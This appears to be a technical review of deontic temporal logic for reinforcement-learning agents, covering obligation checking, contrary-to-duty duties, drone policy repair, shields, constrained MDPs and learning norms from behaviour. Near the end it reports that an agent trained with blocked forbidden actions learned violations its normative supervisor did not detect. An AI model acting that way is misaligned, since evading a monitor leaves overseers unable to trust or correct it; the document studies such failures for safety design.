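In the paper's example, an agent ought to ensure that the medicine cabinet is full. If it isn't, the agent ought to ensure that an order is placed next.

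The formula does not quite express this, because both duties belong to the same moment. If A is about the present and the cabinet is empty, no policy can make it full at this very moment, so the first duty does not exist and the formula is true for an empty reason. If A is about the future, a different difficulty arises. Whether an agent has a duty at m does not vary between the histories through m. So for the formula to hold on a history where the agent breaks the first duty, every optimal policy must ensure XB, and the optimal policies are precisely those that keep the cabinet full. The agent would have to place the order even after filling the cabinet. The second duty should instead attach to the moment that the violation leads to:

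⊗[α s-stit: XA] ∧ X¬A → X⊗[α s-stit: XB].

(The syntax given for EAU has no X in front of an obligation. The syntax for DAU in the 2021 paper does.)

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas test one instance on their delivery drone in high wind, where each move goes as chosen with probability 0.7. They put a high reward on a checkpoint, which gives the drone a duty to reach it at the next step with probability at least 0.7. If the drone ends up to the north instead, towards a playground, it should have a new repair duty to return to the start with probability at least 0.6 and try again. They forced the drone north and tested the repair duty from there. In general, their method is to find the successor states that would indicate a violation and test the repair duty in each. They report no computed probabilities, but a drone that heads back to the start succeeds with probability at least 0.7, so the bound of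 0.6 holds if the optimal policy heads back.

This procedure is sound, and better than the formula printed beside it, which places the repair duty at the start state. There it would mean that the optimal policy returns the drone to the start after two steps with probability at least 0.6. But the optimal policy reaches the checkpoint in one step with probability at least 0.7. Unless it then turns straight back, the probability of being at the start after two steps is at most 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. The formula is then false on a history where the drone goes north, even if the check passes. (The printed formula also puts "next" outside the probability bound. At the next moment the drone either is at the checkpoint or is not, so a bound of 0.7 would demand certainty. The intended content is P≥0.7 [X checkpoint].)

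In the example, the paper describes the drone as slipping north and calls this the violation, but the drone's duty was only to give itself a probability of at least 0.7 of reaching the checkpoint. A drone that chose the right direction met that duty, even if the wind then pushed it off course. Choosing the wrong direction, as a badly trained policy might, would be a real violation. The check cannot distinguish the two cases, because the drone ends up in the same state with the same duties in both.

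### What remains of a broken duty

Before anyone built these checkers, philosophers and computer scientists studied whether unmet duties persist. *Preservation of obligations in a temporal and deontic framework* (Broersen and Brunel, 2007) combines a temporal logic with a deontic logic and counts as ideal only histories that share the actual past. In this system, duties carry forward from a state if and only if no duty about the present moment is violated there. After such a violation, the standard drops to a lower level of ideality.

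DAU has a similar structure. Once the electric car has missed its exit, it can no longer reach the history worth 10, so the best remaining history, worth 5, becomes the standard. This works only if there are enough distinct values. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019) argues briefly that assigning histories only two values can give undesirable results for contrary-to-duty obligations over time. This would happen in the charging tree if the best history were worth 1 and the other two 0. After the missed exit, both remaining actions would tie, and the car would have no duty to do either.

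The standard test for such duties is a puzzle named after the philosopher Roderick Chisholm:

- You ought to help your neighbour.
- If you help, you ought to tell them that you are coming.
- If you do not help, you ought not to tell them.
- You do not help.

The four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the rest. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, in many simple deontic logics they either contradict each other or at least one follows from the rest.

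Telling comes before helping, so a tree with two successive choices can represent the case. The values are invented:

| | Then help | Then do not help |
|---|---|---|
| Tell | 10 | 0 |
| Do not tell | 6 | 4 |

DAU's conditional obligation yields the second and third sentences at the first moment. Telling is better if you help (10 against 6), and keeping quiet is better if you don't (4 against 0). The first sentence requires the strategic ought, because neither first action guarantees that you help, but the only optimal policy is to tell and then help. The sentences are therefore consistent, though neither DAU nor EAU, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas define them, has both operators.

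The fourth sentence is harder to use. The optimal policy includes telling, so you ought to tell even if you are going to stay at home, which makes telling the worst thing you could do. The conditional duty to keep quiet also holds. Which duty should guide you depends on whether you can still choose to go. If your car has broken down, only the right-hand column remains, and ranking the remaining outcomes again gives you an unconditional duty to keep quiet. If you are merely unwilling, helping is still an option in the logic, so the duty to tell stands.

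A ranking that starts afresh at each moment can find the best way to go on after a violation, but it doesn't capture that the duty is owed because of the violation. In an MDP the best actions depend only on the current state, so a drone launched from the northern cell has the same duty to fly to the start as one that strayed there. Likewise, if a robot that broke a promise and one that never made a promise are in the same state, either both ought to apologize or neither ought to. To give only the first robot this duty, the designer has to split the state in two, label one "promise broken", and make apologizing the best action there.

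Broersen (2006), in *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL*, builds the consequence of a violation into the duty. Each obligation specifies something to achieve, a condition before which it must be achieved, and a penalty. A Dutch driver, for instance, must indicate before turning off or be liable to a fine. The duty holds if no strategy lets the driver turn off without first indicating and still avoid the penalty. Broersen includes the condition because a duty just to do something eventually is hard to break. A smoker who ought to stop some day can always claim that the day is still to come, although someone who ought to return a library book some day does break that duty by burning it. The second pattern about charging has the same weakness, since a car that keeps driving may never reach a moment at which it has definitely failed.

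Broersen points out, without developing the idea, that the penalty can itself be an obligation. A designer could then write "deliver by noon, or else owe an apology" as one duty inside another. The agent would owe the apology because the delivery was late, whether or not apologizing scored best on its own values.

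## Changing a policy that fails the check

If an agent's optimal policy violates a requirement, the designer can change the rewards or the policy. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas changed the policy in 2024 for a delivery drone flying in high wind. In the version that Abbas and colleagues describe, the drone carries biohazardous material across a city to a hospital. The reward is 10 for reaching the hospital and −1 for every other cell. The drone moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three with probability 0.1. The most rewarding policy takes the shortest route, which comes too close to a children's playground.

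The design team requires the drone to ensure a probability of at least 0.75 that it never enters the playground, written P≥0.75 [□¬playground]. Without the □, the formula would mean only that the drone is not in the playground now, which is true at the start under any policy. The optimal policy fails this requirement, and the safe route is almost twice as long.

The optimal policy has an expected utility of 142. A single reward of 10 could not produce that much, so the drone presumably keeps receiving 10 per step after it arrives. If the discount factor were 0.95, a drone that arrived after n steps would have a utility of 220 · 0.95ⁿ − 20, which is about 142 for six steps and 105 for eleven. A difference of 10 in utility would then correspond to one or two steps of delay.

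### Differentiating the probability of satisfaction

Abbas and colleagues treat the policy's action probabilities π(a | s) as adjustable parameters and compute how the probability of satisfaction changes with each one. They take the method from *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* (Badings, Junges and colleagues, 2023).

Let x(s) be the probability of ever entering the playground from cell s. It is 1 in the playground and 0 at the hospital, and elsewhere

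x(s) = Σ π(a | s) · x(s, a), where x(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · x(s′).

These equations form a linear system. Differentiating both sides with respect to one parameter gives another linear system with the same matrix, whose solution is the derivative. The result has a simple reading. If the designer moves a small amount δ of probability from action b to action a in cell s, the chance of entering the playground changes by approximately

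δ · N(s) · (x(s, a) − x(s, b)),

where N(s) is the expected number of visits to s before the drone reaches either the playground or the hospital. Suppose that the drone visits a cell 1.3 times per flight on average, and that it later enters the playground with probability 0.4 after "up" and 0.1 after "right". Moving one percentage point from "up" to "right" then lowers the risk by about 0.01 × 1.3 × 0.3 = 0.0039. The gradient of the utility has the same form, with discounted visits and action values in place of N and x.

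Badings and colleagues can also find the k parameters with the largest derivatives without computing the other derivatives, in models with over a million states. This gives a designer a list of the cells where changing the policy matters most.

The method assumes that no transition appears or vanishes as the parameters change. The drone meets this condition because the wind can push it in any direction, whatever it chooses, but the car behind the lorry does not. If the car overtakes with probability p at each step, its probability of ever crashing is 0.03 for every p above zero and 0 at p = 0. The derivative is zero wherever p is positive, so the gradient does not show that staying behind the lorry would be safe.

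### Three ways to search

One way to search is along the straight line between the safest policy and the most rewarding one. At point t on the line, the agent's action probabilities in each state are a weighted average of the two policies' probabilities, with weight t on the most rewarding policy and 1 − t on the safest. Utility does not always rise steadily with t, because an agent that mixes two routes in every state can keep turning back.

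Imagine a drone in a corridor with one door two cells to the right and another three cells to the left. Flights through the right-hand door cross a playground half the time, and flights through the left-hand door never do. The safest policy always goes left. The fastest policy goes right from the start, although from any cell left of the start it would go left, since that door is then nearer. On the line between them, the drone goes right from the start with probability t. In the next cell it goes right again with probability t and otherwise turns back. The expected number of moves is (3 − t)/(1 − t + t²):

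| t | Expected moves | Probability of avoiding the playground |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (safest) | 3 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 3.43 | 0.92 |
| 0.618 | 3.12 | 0.75 |
| 1 (fastest) | 2 | 0.5 |

A search that stops where the line meets the bound of 0.75 returns a policy that is slower and riskier than the safest one. A much better policy, which is not on the line, is for the drone to toss a fair coin in the starting cell and then keep going the same way. This takes 2.5 moves on average and avoids the playground with probability 0.75.

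The other two searches start from the optimal policy and follow gradients. One moves along the average of the probability gradient and the utility gradient. The other alternates. It follows the probability gradient until the bound holds, then the utility gradient until the bound fails, and so on. Abbas and colleagues report these results after 1,000 updates on the windy drone:

| Policy | Probability of avoiding the playground | Expected utility |
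|---|---|---|
| Optimal | below 0.75 | 142 |
| Average gradient | almost 1 | below 110 |
| Alternating gradients | oscillates around 0.75 | almost 120 |

The average gradient overshoots because it ignores the threshold, so it is also not guaranteed to reach the threshold in a harder case. Its direction also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by ten does not change the optimal policy or any obligation, but it makes the utility gradient ten times as long, so the average points closer to the utility gradient unless the program first rescales the two gradients.

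Alternation recovers about ten points of utility and needs only one gradient per update. It gains this utility by using the whole allowance, since at a satisfaction probability of 0.75 one flight in four enters the playground with biohazardous material on board. The average-gradient policy shows that the drone can fly with less risk in the same wind. A designer who chose 0.75 as a loose minimum and expected the drone to do better should set a stricter bound before running the search. Because the probability oscillates, the program should keep the best policy it has seen above the threshold rather than the last one.

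Alternation does not always bring the probability close to the threshold or as high as possible, contrary to what Abbas and colleagues claim. For the car behind the lorry, the probability gradient is zero at the overtaking policy, so the search never leaves that policy, even though staying behind the lorry would be safe.

On the machine used in the paper, computing one gradient took about 0.3 seconds and the search needed roughly 300 updates, or 90 seconds in all. The paper suggests that an agent could therefore adapt to new obligations while running. Until the search finished, the agent would need a safe fallback, such as the safest known policy.

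### Unknown rewards and shields

An agent needs to know the rewards to compute the utility gradient. If it does not know them, it has to learn them by trying actions, and a shield can limit the damage while it learns. A shield checks each action the policy chooses before the agent takes it, and replaces the action if its risk is too high.

Good behaviour behind a shield is weak evidence about the policy. Suppose that a drone next to the playground proposes "right" on every flight and the shield always substitutes "up". The drone stays out of the playground, but its own action probabilities have not changed, and without the shield it would fly in. *RECREG* (2026) describes a related problem in training. If the shield wrongly lets unsafe actions through early on, the policy can get stuck proposing dangerous actions with high rewards unless the training includes a correction. An engineer therefore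 has two chains to check, one for the policy with its shield and one for the policy alone. If only the shielded chain satisfies the bound, the shield is part of the agent and cannot be removed without violating the bound.

A shield can also be too strict for a probabilistic duty. In an example from *ProSh* (2025), the agent may incur an expected cost of at most 0.5, and the best policy within this limit takes a risky action half the time. A classic shield would block that action altogether. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a less strict shield, which requires a model of how the agent's actions lead to unsafe states but not of the rewards. The shield guarantees a minimum probability of avoiding those states during and after training, and still allows the best reward possible under that constraint.

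### The duty about the checkpoint

The windy drone's city also contains a checkpoint, and the 2024 work includes a conditional duty about it, in the form of an implication between two probability bounds. Take, with invented numbers,

P≥0.5 [◇checkpoint] → P≥0.75 [□¬playground].

It is tempting to read this as "if the drone passes the checkpoint, it should very probably avoid the playground". The formula means something else. It compares two probabilities, each taken over all flights, and does not single out the flights that pass the checkpoint. Two policies show how far apart the readings are:

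| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Flights that pass the checkpoint | 40% | 60% |
| Flights that pass it and enter the playground | 40% | 0% |
| Flights that miss it and enter the playground | 0% | 30% |
| The implication | true | false |
| Probability of avoiding the playground, given the checkpoint | 0 | 1 |

The implication is true under policy A because fewer than half of all flights pass the checkpoint, even though every flight that does ends up in the playground. It is false under policy B, even though no flight that passes the checkpoint enters the playground. A repair algorithm given this formula can also satisfy it without making any flight safer. If 50% of flights pass the checkpoint, the algorithm can make the implication true by steering a few of them away from the checkpoint.

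To state the duty flight by flight, the designer can put the implication inside the probability, as in P≥0.75 [◇checkpoint → □¬playground], or bound the conditional probability of □¬playground given ◇checkpoint. Storm can compute such conditional probabilities, as *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* explains. The inner implication is the weaker requirement when few flights pass the checkpoint, because every flight that misses it counts as a success. To state a different duty, that the drone must not enter the playground *before* it has passed the checkpoint, the designer needs the "weak until" operator W. In *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, A W B holds if A stays true until B becomes true, or stays true forever. The duty is then P≥0.75 [¬playground W checkpoint].

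A repaired policy may be unable to carry out such duties even when the formula is right. The searches adjust one set of action probabilities per cell, so the drone has no memory. If it crosses the same cell on the way to the checkpoint and on the way back, it uses the same probabilities both times, so it cannot take the short route before the checkpoint and the long one after it. Splitting every cell into two states, "checkpoint passed" and "checkpoint not yet passed", fixes this. The model doubles in size, and the gradient method then works as before.

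### What the repair leaves unchanged

The repair changes the policy but not the rewards. An MDP's strategic obligations depend on its optimal policies, which the repair does not change, so repeating the check for ⊗[α s-stit: P≥0.75 [□¬playground]] will give the same failure. The repaired drone avoids the playground with probability at least 0.75, but by the logic's definition, its model still has no obligation to do so.

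The repair establishes that this particular policy, in this model, avoids the playground with the required probability. This result is useful, and an ordinary model checker can confirm it on the resulting chain. The duty itself comes from the design team, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge when they call the ethical obligations non-negotiable and assign one to the drone instead of adjusting its rewards.

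A drone that keeps learning from the old rewards is likely to return to the short route, so the designer must either freeze the repaired policy or keep enforcing the constraint during training.

The alternative is to change the rewards until the model has the obligation. Suppose that each move in the corridor has a reward of −1 and that entering the playground adds a further −c. The total reward then averages −(2 + 0.5c) for the right-hand door and −3 for the left-hand door, so the drone ought to go right if c is below 2 and left if c is above 2. Any c above 2 gives the model the obligation to ensure P≥0.75 [□¬playground], but the optimal drone then always takes three moves. The coin-tossing policy, which averages 2.5 moves, is optimal only at c = 2, where going right every time is also optimal and the obligation disappears. A designer who wants the model to have the obligation therefore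 has to accept an average of half a move more per flight than the coin-tossing policy takes. Policy repair avoids the extra half move, but it produces a policy that is not optimal under the agent's own utility.

### Constrained decision processes

The standard formulation of the problem of finding the most rewarding policy that respects a limit is the constrained MDP. Each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent maximizes expected reward while keeping expected cost under a threshold. If both are discounted at the same rate, a linear program finds a globally optimal policy, which gradient search does not guarantee. The program's variables form an occupancy measure, which gives the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state. Expected reward and cost are both linear in these numbers, and dividing each number by the total for its state gives the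 policy.

One objection to using this approach for PCTL bounds is that it discounts the constraint, whereas PCTL probabilities give late and early crashes equal weight. In the lorry example with γ = 0.9, a car that overtakes with probability 1/18 at each step has a discounted crash probability of exactly 0.01, but its actual probability of crashing is 0.03, three times the limit.

*Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2020) handles this mismatch with two occupancy measures, a discounted one for the reward and an undiscounted one for the temporal formula. Both must come from the same policy, which is a nonlinear condition, so the paper restricts the search to deterministic policies on a model enlarged with the formula's memory and solves a mixed integer program. The method covers only formulas that must hold with probability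 1, so it cannot handle a bound of 0.75.

The objection to constrained MDPs holds for the textbook version, but it does not make gradients necessary. A designer can remove the mismatch by adding a step counter to the state. The reward at step t is then multiplied by γᵗ, and the program needs only one, undiscounted occupancy measure. Suppose that the drone's grid has 30 cells and γ is 0.95. With a counter up to 200 and a record of whether the drone has entered the playground, the model has about 12,000 states, which is small for a linear program. After step 200 the drone follows its safest policy. The constraint is then exact, and the cut-off reduces utility by at most 220 · 0.95²⁰⁰, which is less than 0.01.

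The solution may depend on the time, which can be an advantage. For the car behind the lorry with a crash limit of 0.01, the best policy is to overtake at the first step with probability 1/3 and otherwise stay behind forever. Its crash probability is 0.01 and its value is 18.46/3 + 10 × 2/3 = 12.82. The only policy without memory that respects the limit is to stay behind forever, which is worth 10. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) gives an example with the same structure, in which the agent should leave a state with probability 0.2 over the whole run. If its policy depends only on the current state, the agent leaves with probability 0 or 1. It can achieve 0.2 by choosing at random between two fixed policies before the run begins.

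Multi-objective model checking is another option. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) shows how to decide whether one policy can meet probability thresholds for several temporal properties at once, and how to approximate the whole trade-off curve in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. Later work added total rewards. Storm now supports such queries directly, and its tutorial includes one that finds the longest expected game among all policies that win with probability at least 0.6. The corresponding query for the drone would find the smallest expected number of moves to the hospital among policies that avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75. This replaces discounted utility with travel time, which may be what matters to the hospital anyway. In the corridor, the answer would be the coin-tossing policy, with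 an expected 2.5 moves.

The trade-off curve is also more informative than a single repaired policy. The design team could use it to see how much longer the flight becomes at 0.75, 0.9 and 0.99 before choosing a bound. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas recommend working at the level of logic because it makes trade-offs more transparent, and a complete curve makes them clearer than a gradient search that ends at one point.

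### Choosing a method in 2026

For a known model of moderate size and a simple bound like the drone's, linear programming and multi-objective checking are the best choice, because they find the optimum and can prove when no policy satisfies the bound. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* notes that they can solve requirements to avoid several things, each with its own probability, in polynomial time. The paper adds a value-iteration method for a class of formulas with one probability bound inside another, which finds a policy whenever the formula can be satisfied by a small margin. No known algorithm handles policies with memory for all of PCTL.

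Two methods address policies that need both memory and randomness. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) handles one temporal task, subject to a constraint on the probability of completing another, by switching between policies during the run. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) converts the problem of reaching a target while avoiding a danger into a constrained average-reward problem. Neither is a direct substitute for the drone's repair, because a policy that is certain to reach the hospital scores the same on reaching it however long it takes.

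The probabilities in a model built from data are uncertain, so a policy that just meets a bound of 0.75 in the model may fail to meet it in the world. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to compute policies that perform well across a range of probabilities and meet structural constraints, such as limits on how the policy is represented. The paper reports tests on a few hundred benchmarks.

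Gradients are still useful when the model is too large to write down. *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains* (Gall, Hasuo and Seiller, 2026) estimates the gradient from sampled runs instead of solving a linear system. For each run, the program adds up the derivatives of the logarithms of the probabilities of the steps taken, then multiplies the sum by the run's result, such as 1 if the drone avoided the playground and 0 if it did not. The average over many runs is an unbiased estimate of the gradient, provided that runs end with probability 1 and some regularity conditions hold. The method never stores the full transition matrix and also works for continuous states. Each estimate has random error, and Gall and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent does not guarantee a global optimum.

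For neural policies, *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds temporal-logic constraints to proximal policy optimization, a widely used learning algorithm that also follows gradients. After using any of these gradient methods, the designer still has to check the final policy, with a model checker if a finite model is available and otherwise by counting violations over many independent runs.

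## Deriving obligations from a utility-maximizing agent

Checking an obligation or repairing a policy starts with an existing formula. In 2022, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an agent and searching for the obligations that its rewards imply. Designers check only the obligations they think of, so they could easily miss the nurse robot's obligation to speed off to its next patient. A self-driving car's rewards might permit it to endanger other people to protect its passengers, and other drivers who didn't know this couldn't judge how close to get to the car.

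### Too many obligations

The obvious method is to list every formula up to some length and run the model checker on each one. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas report that even a small maximum length can produce more than 100,000 formulas. A rough count for the small grid in their experiment shows why. The grid has 16 named states. With four comparison signs and, say, ten probability thresholds, there are 4 × 10 × 16 × 16 = 10,240 formulas like P≥0.8 [a U b], where a and b are states. Allowing "not" before a, before b and before the whole formula raises the count to 81,920.

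The model checker removes only half of the 81,920 formulas, leaving 40,960 obligations. This is because an agent with a single best first action has, for every formula φ, either a one-step obligation to ensure φ or one to ensure ¬φ. The same holds for strategic obligations when the agent's optimal policy is unique.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found that most of the formulas the program generated at random gave the designer no information, because they were true however the agent acted. One was ¬P≥0.8 [13 U 0], which denies that the agent is sure to have at least an 80 per cent chance of staying in state 13 until it reaches state 0. State 13 is a wall that the agent can never enter, and the agent starts somewhere else, so the probability is always zero.

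### Learning what interests a designer

Their solution is to ask the designer to score a few obligations from 0 (uninteresting) to 100 (maximally interesting), and to let a program learn from the scores. Human scores are slow to collect, so the program has to choose its questions well. It uses Bayesian optimization, a technique for finding the maximum of a function that is expensive to evaluate. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas adapted a version called BOSS, which searches over strings of symbols that obey a grammar. The procedure has five steps:

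1. The program generates random formulas from the grammar and discards those that fail the model checker, until it has a set of valid obligations. The designer scores them.
2. It fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the scores. For any new formula, the model predicts a score and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. It treats formulas as similar if their strings are similar.
3. A genetic algorithm breeds a population of new formulas in search of the one most worth asking about. The program shows the designer the best valid formula it has found.
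4. The designer scores this formula, and the program repeats steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. The genetic algorithm runs once more to produce a final list. Early generations may contain invalid formulas with high predicted scores, but the program increasingly favours valid ones.

In step 3, the program ranks formulas by expected improvement, the average amount by which a formula would beat the best score so far, counting a lower score as zero improvement. For example, suppose the best score so far is 70. The model predicts 65 for one formula, with a standard deviation of 2, and 55 for another, with a standard deviation of 25. The expected improvement is almost zero for the first and about 4 points for the second, so the program asks about the second, although its predicted score is lower. This keeps the program from asking only about slight variations on a formula the designer already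 likes.

### The pilot study

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested the tool with four computer science graduate students who knew formal logic and MDPs. Each student played an evaluator whose system had learned to avoid obstacles and reach a goal. The system moved on a grid called cliff-world, which had a start, a goal, two walls and a cliff that ended the run in failure. Each move went in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three with probability 0.1. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas acknowledge that the grid has no ethical content.

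Each student scored 10 random valid formulas and then 20 more that the program chose one at a time. The program then produced 10 "optimized" formulas and mixed them with 10 new random valid ones, and the student scored all 20.

| | Optimized formulas | Random formulas | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 66.4 | 12.5 | – |
| Standard deviation of scores | 20.9 | 22.0 | – |
| Typical error of the model's predictions (root mean square) | 23.8 | 20.2 | 22.1 |
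| Correlation of predicted and actual scores | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

On average, optimized formulas made up 95 per cent of a student's top quarter, or 19 of the 20 formulas in the four students' top quarters.

The overall correlation of 0.77 comes almost entirely from the gap in average score between the optimized and random formulas. Based on the published means and standard deviations, predicting 66 for every optimized formula and 13 for every random one would give a correlation of about 0.78 with the actual scores and a typical error of about 21.5, slightly better than the model on both measures. This comparison favours the two-number rule, because its numbers are averages of the scores it predicts. Among the optimized formulas, the model's typical error of 23.8 is larger than the standard deviation of 20.9, so it did worse than predicting their mean score every time.

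The tool could therefore separate good formulas from poor ones well enough to give the designer a short list worth reading, but it could hardly rank the formulas on that list.

Random valid formulas are also a weak baseline. Most of them were trivial, and one student gave all ten the same score. A program that removed trivial formulas might have closed much of the gap without learning anything about the student. A fairer test would compare the optimized formulas with random nontrivial ones, or with formulas the students wrote themselves in the same amount of time.

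Shea-Blymyer and Abbas report further weaknesses. The search slowed when all the seed formulas scored low. It also settled quickly on certain features, which made the questions repetitive. Sometimes it concentrated on one state the student liked and neglected others that might have been equally interesting. They suggest asking students to compare pairs of formulas instead of scoring them, and letting students say when they have lost interest in a state.

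The program also had difficulty learning that a tight bound is more interesting than a loose one. P≥0.3 [q] and P≥0.9 [q] differ in a single character, which may be why a model based on similar strings had trouble telling them apart. The search doesn't need to guess thresholds, because the lowest and highest probabilities of an event over all policies are computable, as Makarova and Abbas note. The program could search only for interesting events and have the model checker compute the strongest bound for each.

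### A praised formula that says nothing about the rewards

One optimized formula that interested the evaluators was ¬P≤0.6 [◇14], where state 14 is the goal. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out that the agent can meet this obligation whatever it does first, although the formula looks like a duty to reach the goal with a probability above 0.6.

The reason is the same as for the negated bound in the lorry example. The one-step check leaves later choices open, so the formula holds if *some* later behaviour raises the probability above 0.6, whether or not the agent would choose it.

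The layout of the grid shows how little this requires. The states appear to form rows of five. States 5 to 9 lie along the cliff, states 15 to 19 lie on the far side, and the row between them contains the start (10), the walls (11 and 13) and the goal (14). From the start, the agent can move towards state 5 or state 15, while the other two directions are blocked. These probabilities are calculated here from that layout:

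| First action | Highest probability of reaching the goal | Lowest probability of visiting state 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Towards state 15 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Into the wall or the edge | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Towards state 5, beside the cliff | 0.73 | 0.13 |

Every number in the middle column is above 0.6, so the formula holds after every first action, whatever the rewards. An agent rewarded for jumping off the cliff would have the same "obligation". A student would therefore be wrong to rate the formula highly as confirmation that the agent was heading for the goal.

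Another optimized formula, P≥0.6 [◇15], is more informative. It requires a number in the table's last column to be at least 0.6, which is true only if the agent first moves towards state 15. The obligation therefore means that the agent's best first move is away from the cliff. The table also shows that the bound could be raised to about 0.72.

The dstit operator, which excludes results that were already inevitable, suggests a way to remove empty obligations. A program can apply the same test to each candidate φ:

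- Check φ after every best first action, as before. It must hold each time.
- Check φ after the remaining first actions. It must fail at least once.

This test removes the formulas about the wall and the goal and keeps the one about state 15. In cliff-world it takes at most four model checks per formula, because the agent has four actions. The 2022 logic has only the cstit operator, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas did not include such a test.

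The corresponding test for a strategic obligation is that φ holds under every optimal policy and fails under at least one other policy. P>0.6 [◇14] would pass this test for an agent that heads for the goal, since an agent on the same grid could choose to walk off the cliff. It would fail the test for an agent rewarded for jumping. The evaluators presumably had this formula in mind.

A designer may still want to know what is inevitable. If every policy carried at least a two per cent risk of falling off the cliff, that would be important, but the minimum risk would come from the grid and the wind, and changing the rewards would not lower it. A program could list such facts separately. The test also does not remove the true but weak obligations that arise from Ross's paradox.

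### Norms read off behaviour

Deriving obligations from rewards requires a model of the agent's surroundings and its reward function. When neither is available, a program can try to infer norms from what agents do. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, describe a learner that watches experts perform a task. If all the experts take the same action in a given state, the learner counts that action as obligatory. If they take different actions, it counts each as permitted. It treats any action it has never seen in that state as forbidden.

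Suppose two shoppers in a supermarket both walk north from the entrance. The learner concludes that walking north is obligatory. If a third shopper walks east, the learner drops that obligation and treats both directions as permitted. Further observations can therefore remove supposed obligations that were only habits, but a learner that has watched few shoppers will infer many obligations that don't exist.

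The learner can also form more general norms. It looks for states that all the recorded runs have in common and notes which facts change there. If shoppers take different routes to the baskets but all pick one up, the learner infers that a shopper must have a basket at some point. It similarly infers that shoppers must pay for their items, and that they must have a basket before they pay. Scheutz and Little report that in a simulated supermarket their agent learned faster than the methods they compared it with and violated no norms. Their analysis assumes that every attempted action succeeds, but actions can fail on a grid like cliff-world.

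Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action their learner classifies as obligatory may simply be the best action in that state. For example, experts who all take the shortest route to the checkout are not obeying a norm against detours. Watching behaviour alone doesn't show whether the experts acted out of duty or convenience.

*NormGym* (2026) tests whether current AI agents can work out an unknown norm from the behaviour of others and follow it while completing a task. Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded at both in 55.3 per cent of cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0 per cent. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm raised its rate to 90.7 per cent, so most of its failures came from not discovering the norm. *NormGym* also retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms it had handled perfectly, this time with all the surrounding agents performing an irrelevant extra behaviour.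 GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook this behaviour for the norm, but it kept a perfect record on only six of the eight.

### Whether derived obligations are obligations

In EAU, "best" and "obligatory" are connected by definition, so an agent that acts optimally never violates an obligation. Only a badly trained or malfunctioning agent can. But an agent can also earn less than the maximum reward by behaving well. If the rewards make it best to cross a junction fast despite a five per cent risk of a crash, a car that crosses slowly violates its obligation, though few people would blame it.

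By contrast, in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld (2023) states norms as rules separate from the agent's rewards, and regards the possibility of violation as fundamental to what a norm is. A module called the normative supervisor translates the agent's situation and the rules into a defeasible deontic logic, in which one rule can override another. A theorem prover then works out which actions comply, and the supervisor removes the others from the agent's choices. In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni define a violation in this logic as a situation where one can prove that p ought to be the case but cannot prove p. Rewards do not appear in the definition, so even an agent with the highest possible reward can violate a norm.

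Neufeld illustrates the structure of such rules with traffic law. A driver must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. To apply these rules, an agent also needs a rule that turning right counts as proceeding and a definition of "safe", such as keeping at least a metre from other objects. A program that extracted obligations from a well-trained car might show that the car ought to turn right at a red light when nothing is within a metre, but it would not show that this is an exception to a prohibition. If the legislature abolished the exception, an engineer working with explicit rules could delete one rule, whereas an engineer working with rewards would have to find out which numbers had produced the behaviour.

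The two approaches also differ when an agent cannot meet every requirement. EAU has no conflicting obligations, so any conflict between requirements is resolved in the rewards before the logic applies. For example, a hospital robot in a narrow corridor might have to either block a fire door or push a patient's trolley aside. If blocking the door is worth −5 and pushing the trolley is worth −8, the robot ought to block the door, and it breaks no obligation by doing so. Under explicit rules against both, it would violate a norm either way, and a record of that violation could trigger a further duty, such as calling a nurse to clear the door.

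Explicit rules also have weaknesses. When no action complies, Neufeld's supervisor chooses a "lesser evil" by minimizing the number of violations. Counting violations treats the fire door and the trolley as equally serious, and ranks one grave violation above two minor ones. Numerical values can easily represent such differences in severity. The supervisor also considers only immediate violations, so, as Neufeld and colleagues point out, the agent can't plan ahead to avoid a situation in which every action breaks a rule. Values in an MDP include later consequences. When Neufeld also blocked forbidden actions during training, the agent sometimes learned to commit violations that the supervisor did not detect.

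The best defence of derived obligations is that they describe an agent's rewards without endorsing them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas argue that choosing a utility function already builds in ethical and social values and that designers need to make these values explicit. If a car's rewards oblige it to take a five per cent risk of a crash, the designer wants to know, and a method that reported only respectable obligations would hide the fault. The extracted formulas are also much easier to read than a table of action values, which partly answers Neufeld's criticism that a utility function is hard to inspect when something goes wrong.

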